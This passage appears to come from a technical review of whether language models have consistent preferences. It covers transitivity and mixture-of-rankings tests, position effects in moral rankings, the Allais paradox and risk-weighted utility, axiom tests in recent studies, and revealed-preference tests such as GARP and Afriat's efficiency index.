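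Independent-noise models imply strong transitivity if their random errors all have the same distribution. The chance of choosing A over B, P(AB), then depends only on the gap between their scores and grows with it. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the other two gaps. P(AC) therefore can't be smaller than P(AB) or P(BC).

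Without that proviso, strong transitivity can fail even when scores are fixed and errors are independent. The Thurstone model that gave the car a much larger variance than the two sums of money meets both conditions, yet it picks $3,100 over the car in only 52% of trials, where strong transitivity would require at least 95%. People often violate strong transitivity too. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls the condition very demanding, since most models of random choice don't satisfy it and numerous experiments contradict it.

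### Drawing from several rankings

A model can produce cycles without making any errors if, each time it answers, it draws one of several consistent rankings and follows it. Suppose it draws equally often from ABC, BCA and CAB, written with the best option first. A is above B in ABC and CAB, B is above C in ABC and BCA, and C is above A in BCA and CAB. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The majorities violate even weak transitivity although every ranking is transitive, and repeating the questions will confirm the cycle.

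*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this pattern to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections and to the Marquis de Condorcet, who later formalised it as the voting paradox.

A mixture can't produce every cycle, however. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so

P(AC) ≥ P(AB) + P(BC) − 1.

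A model that draws its choices from consistent rankings can choose C over A no more often than it chooses B over A and C over B combined. If all three steps of a cycle have the same probability, that probability can be at most 2/3. A model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time, therefore isn't drawing from consistent rankings.

A model with several competing orderings might combine them to make each choice. Suppose it ranks three trains ABC by price, BCA by speed and CAB by comfort, and picks whichever train wins on more criteria. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Its preferences are intransitive, even though each criterion gives a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues describe language models as a "parliament of thoughts" whose decisions resemble voting. Voting can produce a cycle with certainty, but their mathematical model instead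 picks one member at random to decide each question.

Combining criteria seems to cause some cycles in practice. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge another model's responses to 100 prompts. Cycles were more common when the judge gave one verdict on a whole checklist than when it compared the responses on each item separately. Some cycles remained in the separate comparisons, so the judge was also inconsistent about single criteria.

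*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples showing that neither weak transitivity nor the mixture condition implies the other. If P(AB) and P(BC) are 1 and P(AC) is 1/2, weak transitivity holds, but a mixture would need P(AC) to be 1. If P(AB) and P(BC) are 0.6 and P(AC) is 0.4, a mixture fits, but weak transitivity fails.

The term "random utility model" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Chawla and colleagues use it for fixed scores plus independent, identically distributed noise, and they state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. In economics, according to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), it refers to models based on probability distributions over strict rankings. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that random utilities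 and mixtures of rankings are equivalent for choices between two options. The three-ranking example is a random utility model in this broader sense, and it doesn't satisfy even weak transitivity.

### Looking for any consistent ranking

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on gambles from earlier studies of people. In one set, which the psychologist Amos Tversky used in 1969, the gambles run in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who overlooks small differences in probability will take the bigger prize whenever two neighbouring gambles come up, but may take the better chance when choosing between the two ends, which completes a cycle. (Even for people, the evidence is disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity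 of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals was lacking.)

The team used five sets of five gambles and wrote the probabilities and prizes in six formats. Each model answered every question ten times, with a different random seed each time, and saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 60,000 choices. The appendix lists one of the ten seeds twice, so some answers may be duplicates. For each combination of model, gamble set and format, the team calculated two Bayes factors, one for weak transitivity and one for the mixture of orderings. A Bayes factor here is the probability of the observed choices under the transitive model, divided by their probability under a model that allows any choice probabilities. The team counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence of a violation.

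Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 fell below that threshold. Ten of these were for the mixture and one was for weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions, and 7 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from a single format, which used percentages and dollar signs. Song and colleagues suggest that the further training may have caused the violations.

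The base models may instead have passed these tests because they had few preferences. A model that always picks the first gamble splits 10–10 on every pair once the two orders are pooled. A 50–50 split on every pair satisfies weak transitivity, strong transitivity and the mixture condition, and even counts as strong evidence for the mixture. Song and colleagues note that only about 5% of all possible choice probabilities for five options fit a mixture, so a model whose probabilities clearly lie in that region can get a Bayes factor of up to about 20, and 50–50 lies near the region's centre. The base models' choices consistently favoured the mixture, as random or position-based answers would.

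Wasson and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers from the Llama study, avoided sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly. They showed models one-sentence descriptions of two moral wrongs and asked which was worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. The models saw each pair in both orders, which gives 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model. All five models answered without reasoning first.

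| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit one ranking at 90% or more on every pair | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models have only partial and unstable rankings. The 36 sets are still far more than chance would give, since only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of pairwise winners among seven options, or 0.24%, contain no cycle. The low number in the last column should also be read with care, because the mixture condition is sensitive to small errors. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 91% of the time. It follows one ranking very firmly, yet it fails because its 9% error rate on the last pair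 exceeds the other two error rates combined, which total 2%. A model that fails the mixture test is therefore not necessarily less orderly than one that passes. At least three of the eight sets in the middle column failed it.

More seriously, many of the rankings depended on the order in which the situations were presented. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two situations in every pair, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. At one severity level, Grok first ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven acts. After the swap, it ranked that act second from last, and the worst act was now a man cancelling a blind date as soon as he sees the woman. Llama 4 and Gemini each had a level at which the ranking reversed except for one neighbouring pair.

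Choosing by position could produce this pattern. If the first situation in each pair is always the one that comes earlier in some fixed list, a model that always answers "1" will appear to rank the situations in the order of the list. Swapping the order within each pair will then reverse the ranking. Such a model passes every test of transitivity within each order of presentation, even though it has no moral preferences. A ranking is therefore weak evidence of moral preferences unless it stays the same after the swap. GPT-5.2, the most stable of the five models, kept the same result at only three of six levels.

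Averaging hides these patterns. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture condition, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as most people do. Gemini's average fits a mixture even though none of its 12 sets does. The paper states that the averages for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of their individual rankings, but its tables show that GPT-5.2's average ranking appears in both orders at one severity level. Averaging can also create a cycle. If P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another, each set fits a ranking, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 fit none.

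### Testing for one ordering plus noise

Chawla and colleagues looked for violations of strong transitivity, which can occur even when a model's preferences contain no cycle. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars. Every pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

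For each set of three items, the team measured how far P(AC) fell short of the larger of P(AB) and P(BC), then averaged the shortfalls. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they scored each item by its average win rate, fitted a curve that turns gaps between scores into choice probabilities, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from those probabilities. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, and it stayed larger when the wording and order were held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

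Some of these excesses are tiny, and with enough answers even a negligible departure becomes statistically significant. The typical excess shortfall was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, compared with 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of preferences with independent, identically distributed noise fits the answers. They include the statistical model fitted by Mazeika and colleagues among those they reject, but that model gives each outcome its own variance, so it doesn't have to satisfy strong transitivity. The team controlled for wording and order, but not for the possibility that an AI model favours certain answer letters. According to the published procedure, the software draws two random letters for each pair of items, and each item keeps its letter for every wording and both orders. If an AI model favours certain letters, the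 same item benefits every time the pair comes up, and no single list of scores could account for the result.

### Plural preferences and the size of Denver

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models contain several orderings. Their mixture model gives ordering k a weight π_k, a score θ_ik for each item i, and a probability α_k of choosing by coin flip. The probability of choosing i over j is

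P(ij) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)],

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). They allowed up to five orderings and summarised the weights as an effective number, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k). This equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Human answers to the Moral Machine gave weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, or an effective number of 2.57. The largest human component protects children and pregnant women, and the next largest protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law.

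| Effective number of orderings | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

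\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The main evidence for several orderings comes from prediction. When the team fitted the model to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest, the mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. The orderings could also plausibly come from the text language models learn from, which was written by millions of people with incompatible values.

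But the same method also finds several orderings for factual questions. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B places it 3rd in two components, which together have 41% of the weight, and 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call the factual results "structured confusion" but interpret the moral results as value pluralism. That distinction comes entirely from knowing what the questions were about, and nothing in the fitted model supports it. A language model that is confused about which moral considerations apply could produce the same component counts as one with several coherent moral outlooks.

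A low count doesn't indicate a coherent outlook either. OLMo has a single ordering for half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without relevant knowledge may produce one uninformative ranking. Counts close to five are also uncertain, because the method allows at most five orderings and was less accurate on simulated data that contained five.

The mixture also doesn't explain many of the violations. Gemma 3 has one ordering on jokes, cities and half-lives, and a single ordering with coin flips always satisfies strong transitivity, yet the model violates it on all three tasks. Something other than competing orderings must cause those violations, such as a preference for certain letters or errors correlated between items, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate from a mixture.

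It is also unclear what "drawing an ordering" would mean for some of these models. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it might focus on age in one response and social status in another, and each could lead to its own ranking. Qwen 2.5 answers directly. With the prompt fixed, its only random step is the choice of output tokens, and it doesn't first select one of its 4.48 effective orderings of half-lives. For this model, the mixture at best summarizes how its probabilities vary from pair to pair. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had such orderings.

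Separate answers about pairs are weak evidence that a model answers from one coherent ordering at a time, since very different processes can produce the same probabilities. A 50–50 split on every pair could come from equal shares of the rankings ABC and CBA, from equal shares of all six possible rankings, or from coin flips. Asking for several comparisons in one reply would be more informative. A model that draws equally from ABC, BCA and CAB will produce a cycle one time in three if a tester asks the three questions separately, but never if it draws one ordering and uses it for a whole reply. Consistent replies would not prove the claim, because a model can read its earlier answers and stick to them, but frequent cycles within single replies would be strong evidence against it.

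## Gambles: independence and expected utility

A language model that ranks lotteries by their worst possible outcome has complete and transitive preferences but does not maximise expected utility. It prefers a certain $20 to a certain $10. But it is indifferent between a coin flip for $20 or nothing and a coin flip for $10 or nothing, because both flips have the same worst outcome. This violates independence, which requires the model to keep its preference for the $20 when both prizes are mixed with the same chance of nothing.

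Completeness and transitivity alone allow an agent to value each lottery separately. Independence links these values by implying that moving one percentage point of probability from winning nothing to winning $1 million adds the same amount of utility whatever else the lottery contains. This is why Mazeika and colleagues could check a lottery's fitted utility against its expected utility.

### The Allais choices

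Allais's first choice is between these two lotteries:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

His second choice is between another two:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk losing a certain million, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower in exchange for a much larger prize.

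No utility function fits both preferences. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If the agent prefers A to B, then

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀.

Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides gives

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Adding 0.89u₀ to both sides gives

0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀ > 0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀.

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D, so the agent must prefer C to D. The derivation works for any values of the three utilities, so even if an extra $4 million means little to someone who already has $1 million, that can't explain choosing A and D.

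The conflict with independence is just as direct. Let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A gives an 11% chance of $1 million, B gives an 11% chance of G, and both give $1 million the rest of the time. C and D offer the same 11% chances as A and B respectively, but give nothing the rest of the time. By independence, the agent should prefer A to B if and only if it prefers $1 million to G, and it should prefer C to D under the same condition.

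### Whether the pattern is irrational

Savage admitted in 1954 that he had at first preferred A and D himself. He changed his mind after picturing the choices as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

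If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. The choice within each pair therefore matters only for tickets 1 to 11, where A is identical to C and B to D. Applying the sure-thing principle, Savage concluded that his preference for D was a mistake and switched to C.

The argument assumes that an agent should judge a gamble one ticket at a time. Those who defend choosing A and D deny this, because A guarantees a million and no single column of the table shows that guarantee. Some of them account for it in the outcomes, by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as worse than plain nothing. Buchak keeps the outcomes the same and changes how the agent combines them.

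Her theory, which she set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), is called risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble that yields a better outcome y with probability p and otherwise a worse outcome x, the formula is

REU = u(x) + r(p)[u(y) − u(x)].

The agent starts from the utility of the worse outcome and adds a share r(p) of the possible improvement, where p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a fair coin flip adds a quarter of the improvement instead of half.

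With more outcomes, the agent starts from the worst and adds each step up, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose u₀ = 0, u₁ = 1, u₅ = 2 and r(p) = p². Then

REU(A) = 1,

REU(B) = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901,

REU(C) = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121,

REU(D) = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

This agent chooses A and D. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D.

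Expected utility theory allows for some caution. As Buchak points out, most people would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150, and they don't seem irrational. Bernoulli explained such preferences by making utility the logarithm of wealth. If the sums are a person's whole wealth, his formula values the gamble at a certain $86.60. A risk-weighted agent whose utility is the number of dollars would value it the same if r(0.5) were 0.366. So we can't tell from one gamble whether an agent is cautious because extra money matters less to it or because it gives more weight to bad results. The Allais choices can distinguish the two, because only the second kind of caution leads an agent to choose A and D.

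One argument for averaging is that the average result of repeated gambles approaches their expected value in the long run. That is a good reason to use expected utility for thousands of small, unrelated bets, but it doesn't apply to someone who will be offered a million dollars only once. A stronger objection to risk-weighting is that it can make an agent go back on its own plans. The agent above prefers A to B. Suppose it takes A and then learns that the winning ticket is among the first eleven. It now compares a certain million, worth 1, with G, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and would like to swap. That would give it exactly what B offered. Whether anyone can profit from this is a separate dispute.

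The Allais pattern looks easier to defend than a preference cycle if it comes from a stable attitude to risk. We can test a language model for such an attitude by checking whether one risk function accounts for its choices across many gambles. Buchak's defence doesn't apply to a model that chooses A and D but shows no such regularity elsewhere.

The pattern may not violate independence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained it in 1986 by giving up completeness instead. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, like the earlier agent with two ways of valuing a car. Both have u₀ = 0 and u₁ = 1, but the first sets u₅ at 1.05, which favours A and C, and the second sets it at 1.2, which favours B and D. The agent then has no preference between the options in either choice. It might take A because A is safe and D because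 D's prize is bigger, without violating independence.

### Sparks of Rationality

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak and colleagues, January 2026) tests language models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The models, all open-weight and small by current standards, include Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. Tak and colleagues could switch Qwen3's reasoning on and off, and they compared the "Think" version of Olmo 3 with the "Instruct" version, which answers directly.

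The models had to answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Each axiom had its own test and its own score:

- Completeness: the model saw each pair in both orders, such as $100 today against $105 tomorrow. The score is the share of pairs for which it chose the same option both times.
- Transitivity: the model made all three comparisons among three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs one, and staying silent at the same cost. The score is the share of such triples without a cycle.
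- Continuity: the model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble paying $30 with probability p and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. It lost marks if it switched between the two more than once.
- Independence: the model chose between two lotteries, then between mixtures of each with the same third lottery. The score is the share of cases in which its preference stayed the same.

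Models consistently showed higher compliance with the axioms when they reasoned. Tak and colleagues also tried to induce emotions, either by telling a model to pretend to feel them or by adding a vector to its internal activations. Compliance fell as the induced emotion grew stronger. In a separate set of risky choices, Qwen3-8B almost never gambled when told to act afraid.

The prompts for continuity and independence add the sentence "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." Tak and colleagues included it because both tests need options with a known ranking, but it also gives the model a rule that determines the answers. The gamble in the continuity test is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, so a model that follows the instruction takes the $20 when p is below 50% and the gamble when p is above it. A high score shows that the model can calculate an average and apply a goal it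 was given. Without a given goal, the model might have quite a different attitude to risk, or none.

The published independence example is also too easy. The first option is a 67% chance of $30, the second is a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the first, including a risk-weighted agent that would choose A and D in Allais's problem. A model can fail this item through carelessness, but not because it has the preferences that made independence controversial.

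The continuity test measures something other than continuity. A model that switches from the sure $20 to the gamble, back again, and then once more to the gamble could have perfectly continuous preferences, with a point of indifference at each switch. What it violates is monotonicity, the requirement to prefer a higher chance of the better prize, which follows from independence. In fact no finite set of choices can violate continuity. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, makes this point about continuity conditions in general. A model that refused the gamble at 95% might still accept it at 99.9%. Buchanan and Foster took a different approach and followed the logits as one portfolio gradually turned into another, and they found smooth, monotone movement. (The "independence" that their models often violated is a separate axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns adding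 options to a menu.)

Some other results in *Sparks of Rationality* better reflect the models' own attitudes, because the prompts didn't set a goal. Models chose between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payout was up to 15% higher or lower. Without reasoning, their choices often barely depended on which was worth more. With reasoning, they moved sharply towards the gamble once its average payout exceeded the sure sum, and the fitted utility functions were nearly straight lines. So reasoning models seem to maximise expected money by default, and the extra sentence may have changed their answers less than its wording suggests.

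It is still unclear whose preferences these are. In one published example, Qwen3-8B picks $30 over $20 after reasoning mostly about how to interpret the question. The reasoning covers the model's inability to receive money, the option of answering "Indifferent", and which answer the user expects.

Reasoning did not remove every anomaly. On average, Qwen3-4B would sell household objects for $5.17 but pay $7.89 to buy them, whereas people usually ask more than they would pay. Most models also nearly always preferred betting on red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to betting on red from an urn with an unknown mix, which Tak and colleagues call ambiguity aversion. This preference alone is consistent with expected utility, since a model might believe that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls. A tester would have to offer the same bets on black as well, and a conflict would appear if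 the model avoided the unknown urn again.

### Other risky choices, and textbook answers

Few studies seem to have tested Allais's choices directly on recent models, though several come close. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) had 20 models and 360 people choose between gambles that resembled classic examples without copying them. The study varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, and the explanation requested, then compared the answers with those of a hypothetical agent that always maximises expected money. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), below 0.5 for four conversational models, and 0.14 for people, though people tend to depart from this benchmark on gambles of this kind.

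These correlations don't measure compliance with independence. An agent that is cautious about money can satisfy all four axioms, but it would score poorly against a benchmark that ignores risk. However, the models that score near 1 are unlikely to show the Allais pattern in gambles of this kind, because an agent that maximises expected money takes B, which is worth $1.39 million on average, and D, which is worth $500,000 on average compared with $110,000 for C.

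Models may choose differently when a gamble is presented in a story rather than as a plain list of prizes and probabilities. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested models, including some that reason before answering, on a range of scenarios and found that their choices often followed prospect theory. This is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people depart from expected utility, in which people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Much of the variation in the models' choices depended on the context. A model may treat a list of percentages as an arithmetic problem but not a crisis described in prose, in which case the results from lists and stories don't contradict each other.

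Familiarity is a particular problem with Allais's own numbers, which appear in textbooks with the usual human answers and an explanation of why those answers violate the theory. A model may therefore be repeating the textbook lesson if it picks B and D, or the usual human answers if it picks A and D. Ge and colleagues used altered gambles, which makes it unlikely that reasoning models merely remember specific answers, but the models could still have learned a general method of multiplying, adding and picking the larger number. Comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning makes the difference. Applying such a method is a real ability, unlike recalling a memorised answer, but models may use it only when a question looks like a calculation.

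Two other studies try to avoid testing models on problems they already know. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers models lotteries in invented currencies, such as an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas against 8 Tenits for certain, for which no textbook answer exists. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) changes the structure of the St. Petersburg lottery, which has an infinite expected value. A model that offers a small, humanlike sum to play the original version may not adjust its offer sensibly when the rules change.

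Changing the numbers in an Allais test can also make it more sensitive to a preference for certainty. The $5 million prize makes both decisions easy for a model that maximises expected money. If the larger prize is $1.15 million instead, B is worth $1.005 million and D is worth $115,000, each only $5,000 more than the alternative. Even a slight extra weight on certainty could then lead the model to choose A while still choosing D.

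Random answers complicate the comparison less here than in some other tests. Suppose a model's choices follow the softmax formula, with expected utilities as the fixed scores. A's advantage over B is 0.11u₁ − 0.10u₅ − 0.01u₀, and C's advantage over D is the same, so the model should choose A over B as often as it chooses C over D.

This isn't true of the common ratio effect, another well-known test. People often prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so the gap in expected utility is a quarter as large. A model that chose the $3,000 in 80% of trials in the first pair should choose it in only 59% in the second. A tester who expected equal percentages would wrongly see a violation, but a fall below 50% would be a real one. Similar concerns apply to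 the evidence from people. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) concludes that, by a stricter criterion, experiments on the common ratio effect largely fail to reject expected utility.

A different issue arises when a model chooses on someone else's behalf. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study of aligning AI with human preferences, includes common-ratio pairs and pairs like Allais's in its lottery questions for human subjects. If a person knowingly prefers A and D, an assistant that chooses them for her has followed her wishes accurately and should not be marked down for violating independence.

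### Choices that nearly satisfy the axioms

Real choices seldom satisfy the axioms exactly. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that violates them only slightly is still close to expected utility.

They value every lottery the way the traveller at the airport valued tomorrow's flight, by finding what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would be equally good. She valued that flight at 0.7, and next week's flight is the worst outcome, with a value of 0, so she should value an even chance of either flight at 0.35. If she finds that gamble only as good as a 33% chance of getting home tonight, the best outcome, her error is 0.02.

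Suppose that all such errors are smaller than some number ε, and that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Suppose also that it always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, and that the best and worst lotteries are sure things. Chambers and Echenique show that there are then two functions, both running from 0 to 1. The function u represents the agent's actual preferences, and ℓ is an expected utility function. They agree on every sure outcome, and for a lottery P with n possible outcomes, where n is at least 2,

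|u(P) − ℓ(P)| < (n − 1)ε.

There is also a partial converse. If u and ℓ are everywhere within ε of each other, the errors are below 4ε.

A nearby expected utility function doesn't always give the right ranking. The traveller's lotteries L and M had three outcomes each and expected utilities of 0.64 and 0.66. With ε = 0.02, her actual values could differ from these by almost 0.04, so she might prefer L. But if someone chose for her by picking the option with the higher ℓ, she would value it at most slightly less than the other, by less than twice the bound, or 0.08 on her own scale. The guarantee weakens as lotteries become more complicated. With the same ε and 51 possible outcomes, the bound reaches 1, which is the whole scale.

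Pass rates such as those in *Sparks of Rationality* don't estimate ε, because they ignore the size of each violation. Two models might each fail five independence tests in a hundred and receive the same score, even if one fails by tiny margins and the other by half the scale. Andrews argues for continuous measures of violation, which would distinguish the two models and which equal zero exactly when some objective of the required kind fits the choices. But ε is a limit on the largest error over all lotteries, and a finite test can only show that it is at least as large as the worst error found. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a model whose preferences change with the order of the options, because such a model has no single ranking for u to represent.

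The size of a violation can also depend on how testers measure it. Chambers and Echenique illustrate their idea with the common ratio effect, using a version of prospect theory fitted to human choices. Raising the 25% chance of $3,000 to 27% is enough to make the simulated chooser prefer it, which removes the conflict. The tester can also remove the conflict by raising the 80% chance of $4,000 until the chooser prefers it to a certain $3,000. By the same formula, that chance has to rise to about 94%. The violation is therefore 2 percentage points by one measure and about 14 by the other, so testers need to decide on one measure before they see the results.

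The range of outcomes also matters, because the scale runs from the worst outcome to the best. If a test includes both a devastating asteroid impact and a kayak, the difference between $20 and $30 on that scale may be far smaller than 0.02. A model could then be inconsistent in every choice about money and still count as very close to an expected utility maximiser.

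## Testing a whole set of choices: budgets, bets and prices

A model can pass a transitivity test on every triple a tester picks even though its answers as a whole fit no utility function. Economists test purchases more thoroughly by collecting what a shopper bought at different prices and checking whether any utility function could have led to those purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson in 1938 and the central theorem to Sydney Afriat in 1967.

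### Purchases that conflict

Suppose a model has 10 points to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost 1 point and pears cost 2, it spends all 10 points on 2 apples and 4 pears. When apples cost 2 points and pears cost 1, it spends all 10 on 4 apples and 2 pears.

At the first prices, the second basket would have cost only 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 points. The model could have bought it and spent the other 2 points on more fruit, so if more fruit is better, the model must prefer the first basket. At the second prices, the first basket would also have cost 8 points, so by the same reasoning the model must prefer the second basket, and no utility function can rank each basket above the other.

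Let pᵢ be the prices at the i-th choice and xᵢ the bundle the agent bought, so that pᵢ·xⱼ is what bundle xⱼ would have cost at those prices. If pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, the agent could have afforded xⱼ, so its choice reveals that it ranks xᵢ at least as high. If xⱼ would have cost less than xᵢ, the choice reveals a strict preference for xᵢ. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of these revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, the choice of xⱼ does not reveal a strict preference for xⱼ over xᵢ. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes a violation as a cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one step is strict.

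Afriat's theorem states that, for any finite set of choices from budgets, three claims are equivalent:

- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each per choice, such that Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ(pⱼ·xᵢ − pⱼ·xⱼ) for every pair of choices.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function gives each chosen bundle at least as much utility as any other bundle the agent could have afforded at the time.

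The numbers Uᵢ are the utilities of the chosen bundles, and λⱼ is roughly what an extra point was worth to the agent at choice j. For the fruit, the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive.

If the model had bought 4 apples and 3 pears at the first prices, and 3 apples and 4 pears at the second, each basket would have cost 11 points at the other prices, so the choices would not conflict. Many utility functions would fit them, including one that takes the smaller of (apples + 2 × pears) and (2 × apples + pears). Under that function, both baskets score 10, and no basket the model could afford on either occasion scores more.

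The theorem needs the assumption that more is better in some sense, because an agent that was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything without contradicting itself. Requiring the utility function to be concave does not make the test stricter. As Andrews notes, if the data fit a utility function for which there is always a slightly better bundle nearby, they also fit a concave one.

### How bad is a violation?

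GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase among many can cause a failure. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports that only 20 of 154 people passed it over 50 budgets. Economists therefore usually add the critical cost efficiency index, a score that Afriat introduced in the early 1970s.

The calculation multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a revealed preference only if the rejected bundle fits within the reduced budget. Lowering e discards more comparisons. The index is the highest e at which no conflict remains (more precisely, the upper limit of such values). In the fruit example, each rejected basket cost 8 of the 10 points. At any e above 0.8, both strict preferences remain and contradict each other. At 0.8, each rejected basket costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and the conflict disappears. The index is therefore 0.8.

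Roughly, an agent with an index of 0.8 makes choices that fit a utility function if we allow it to waste up to 20% of its budget.

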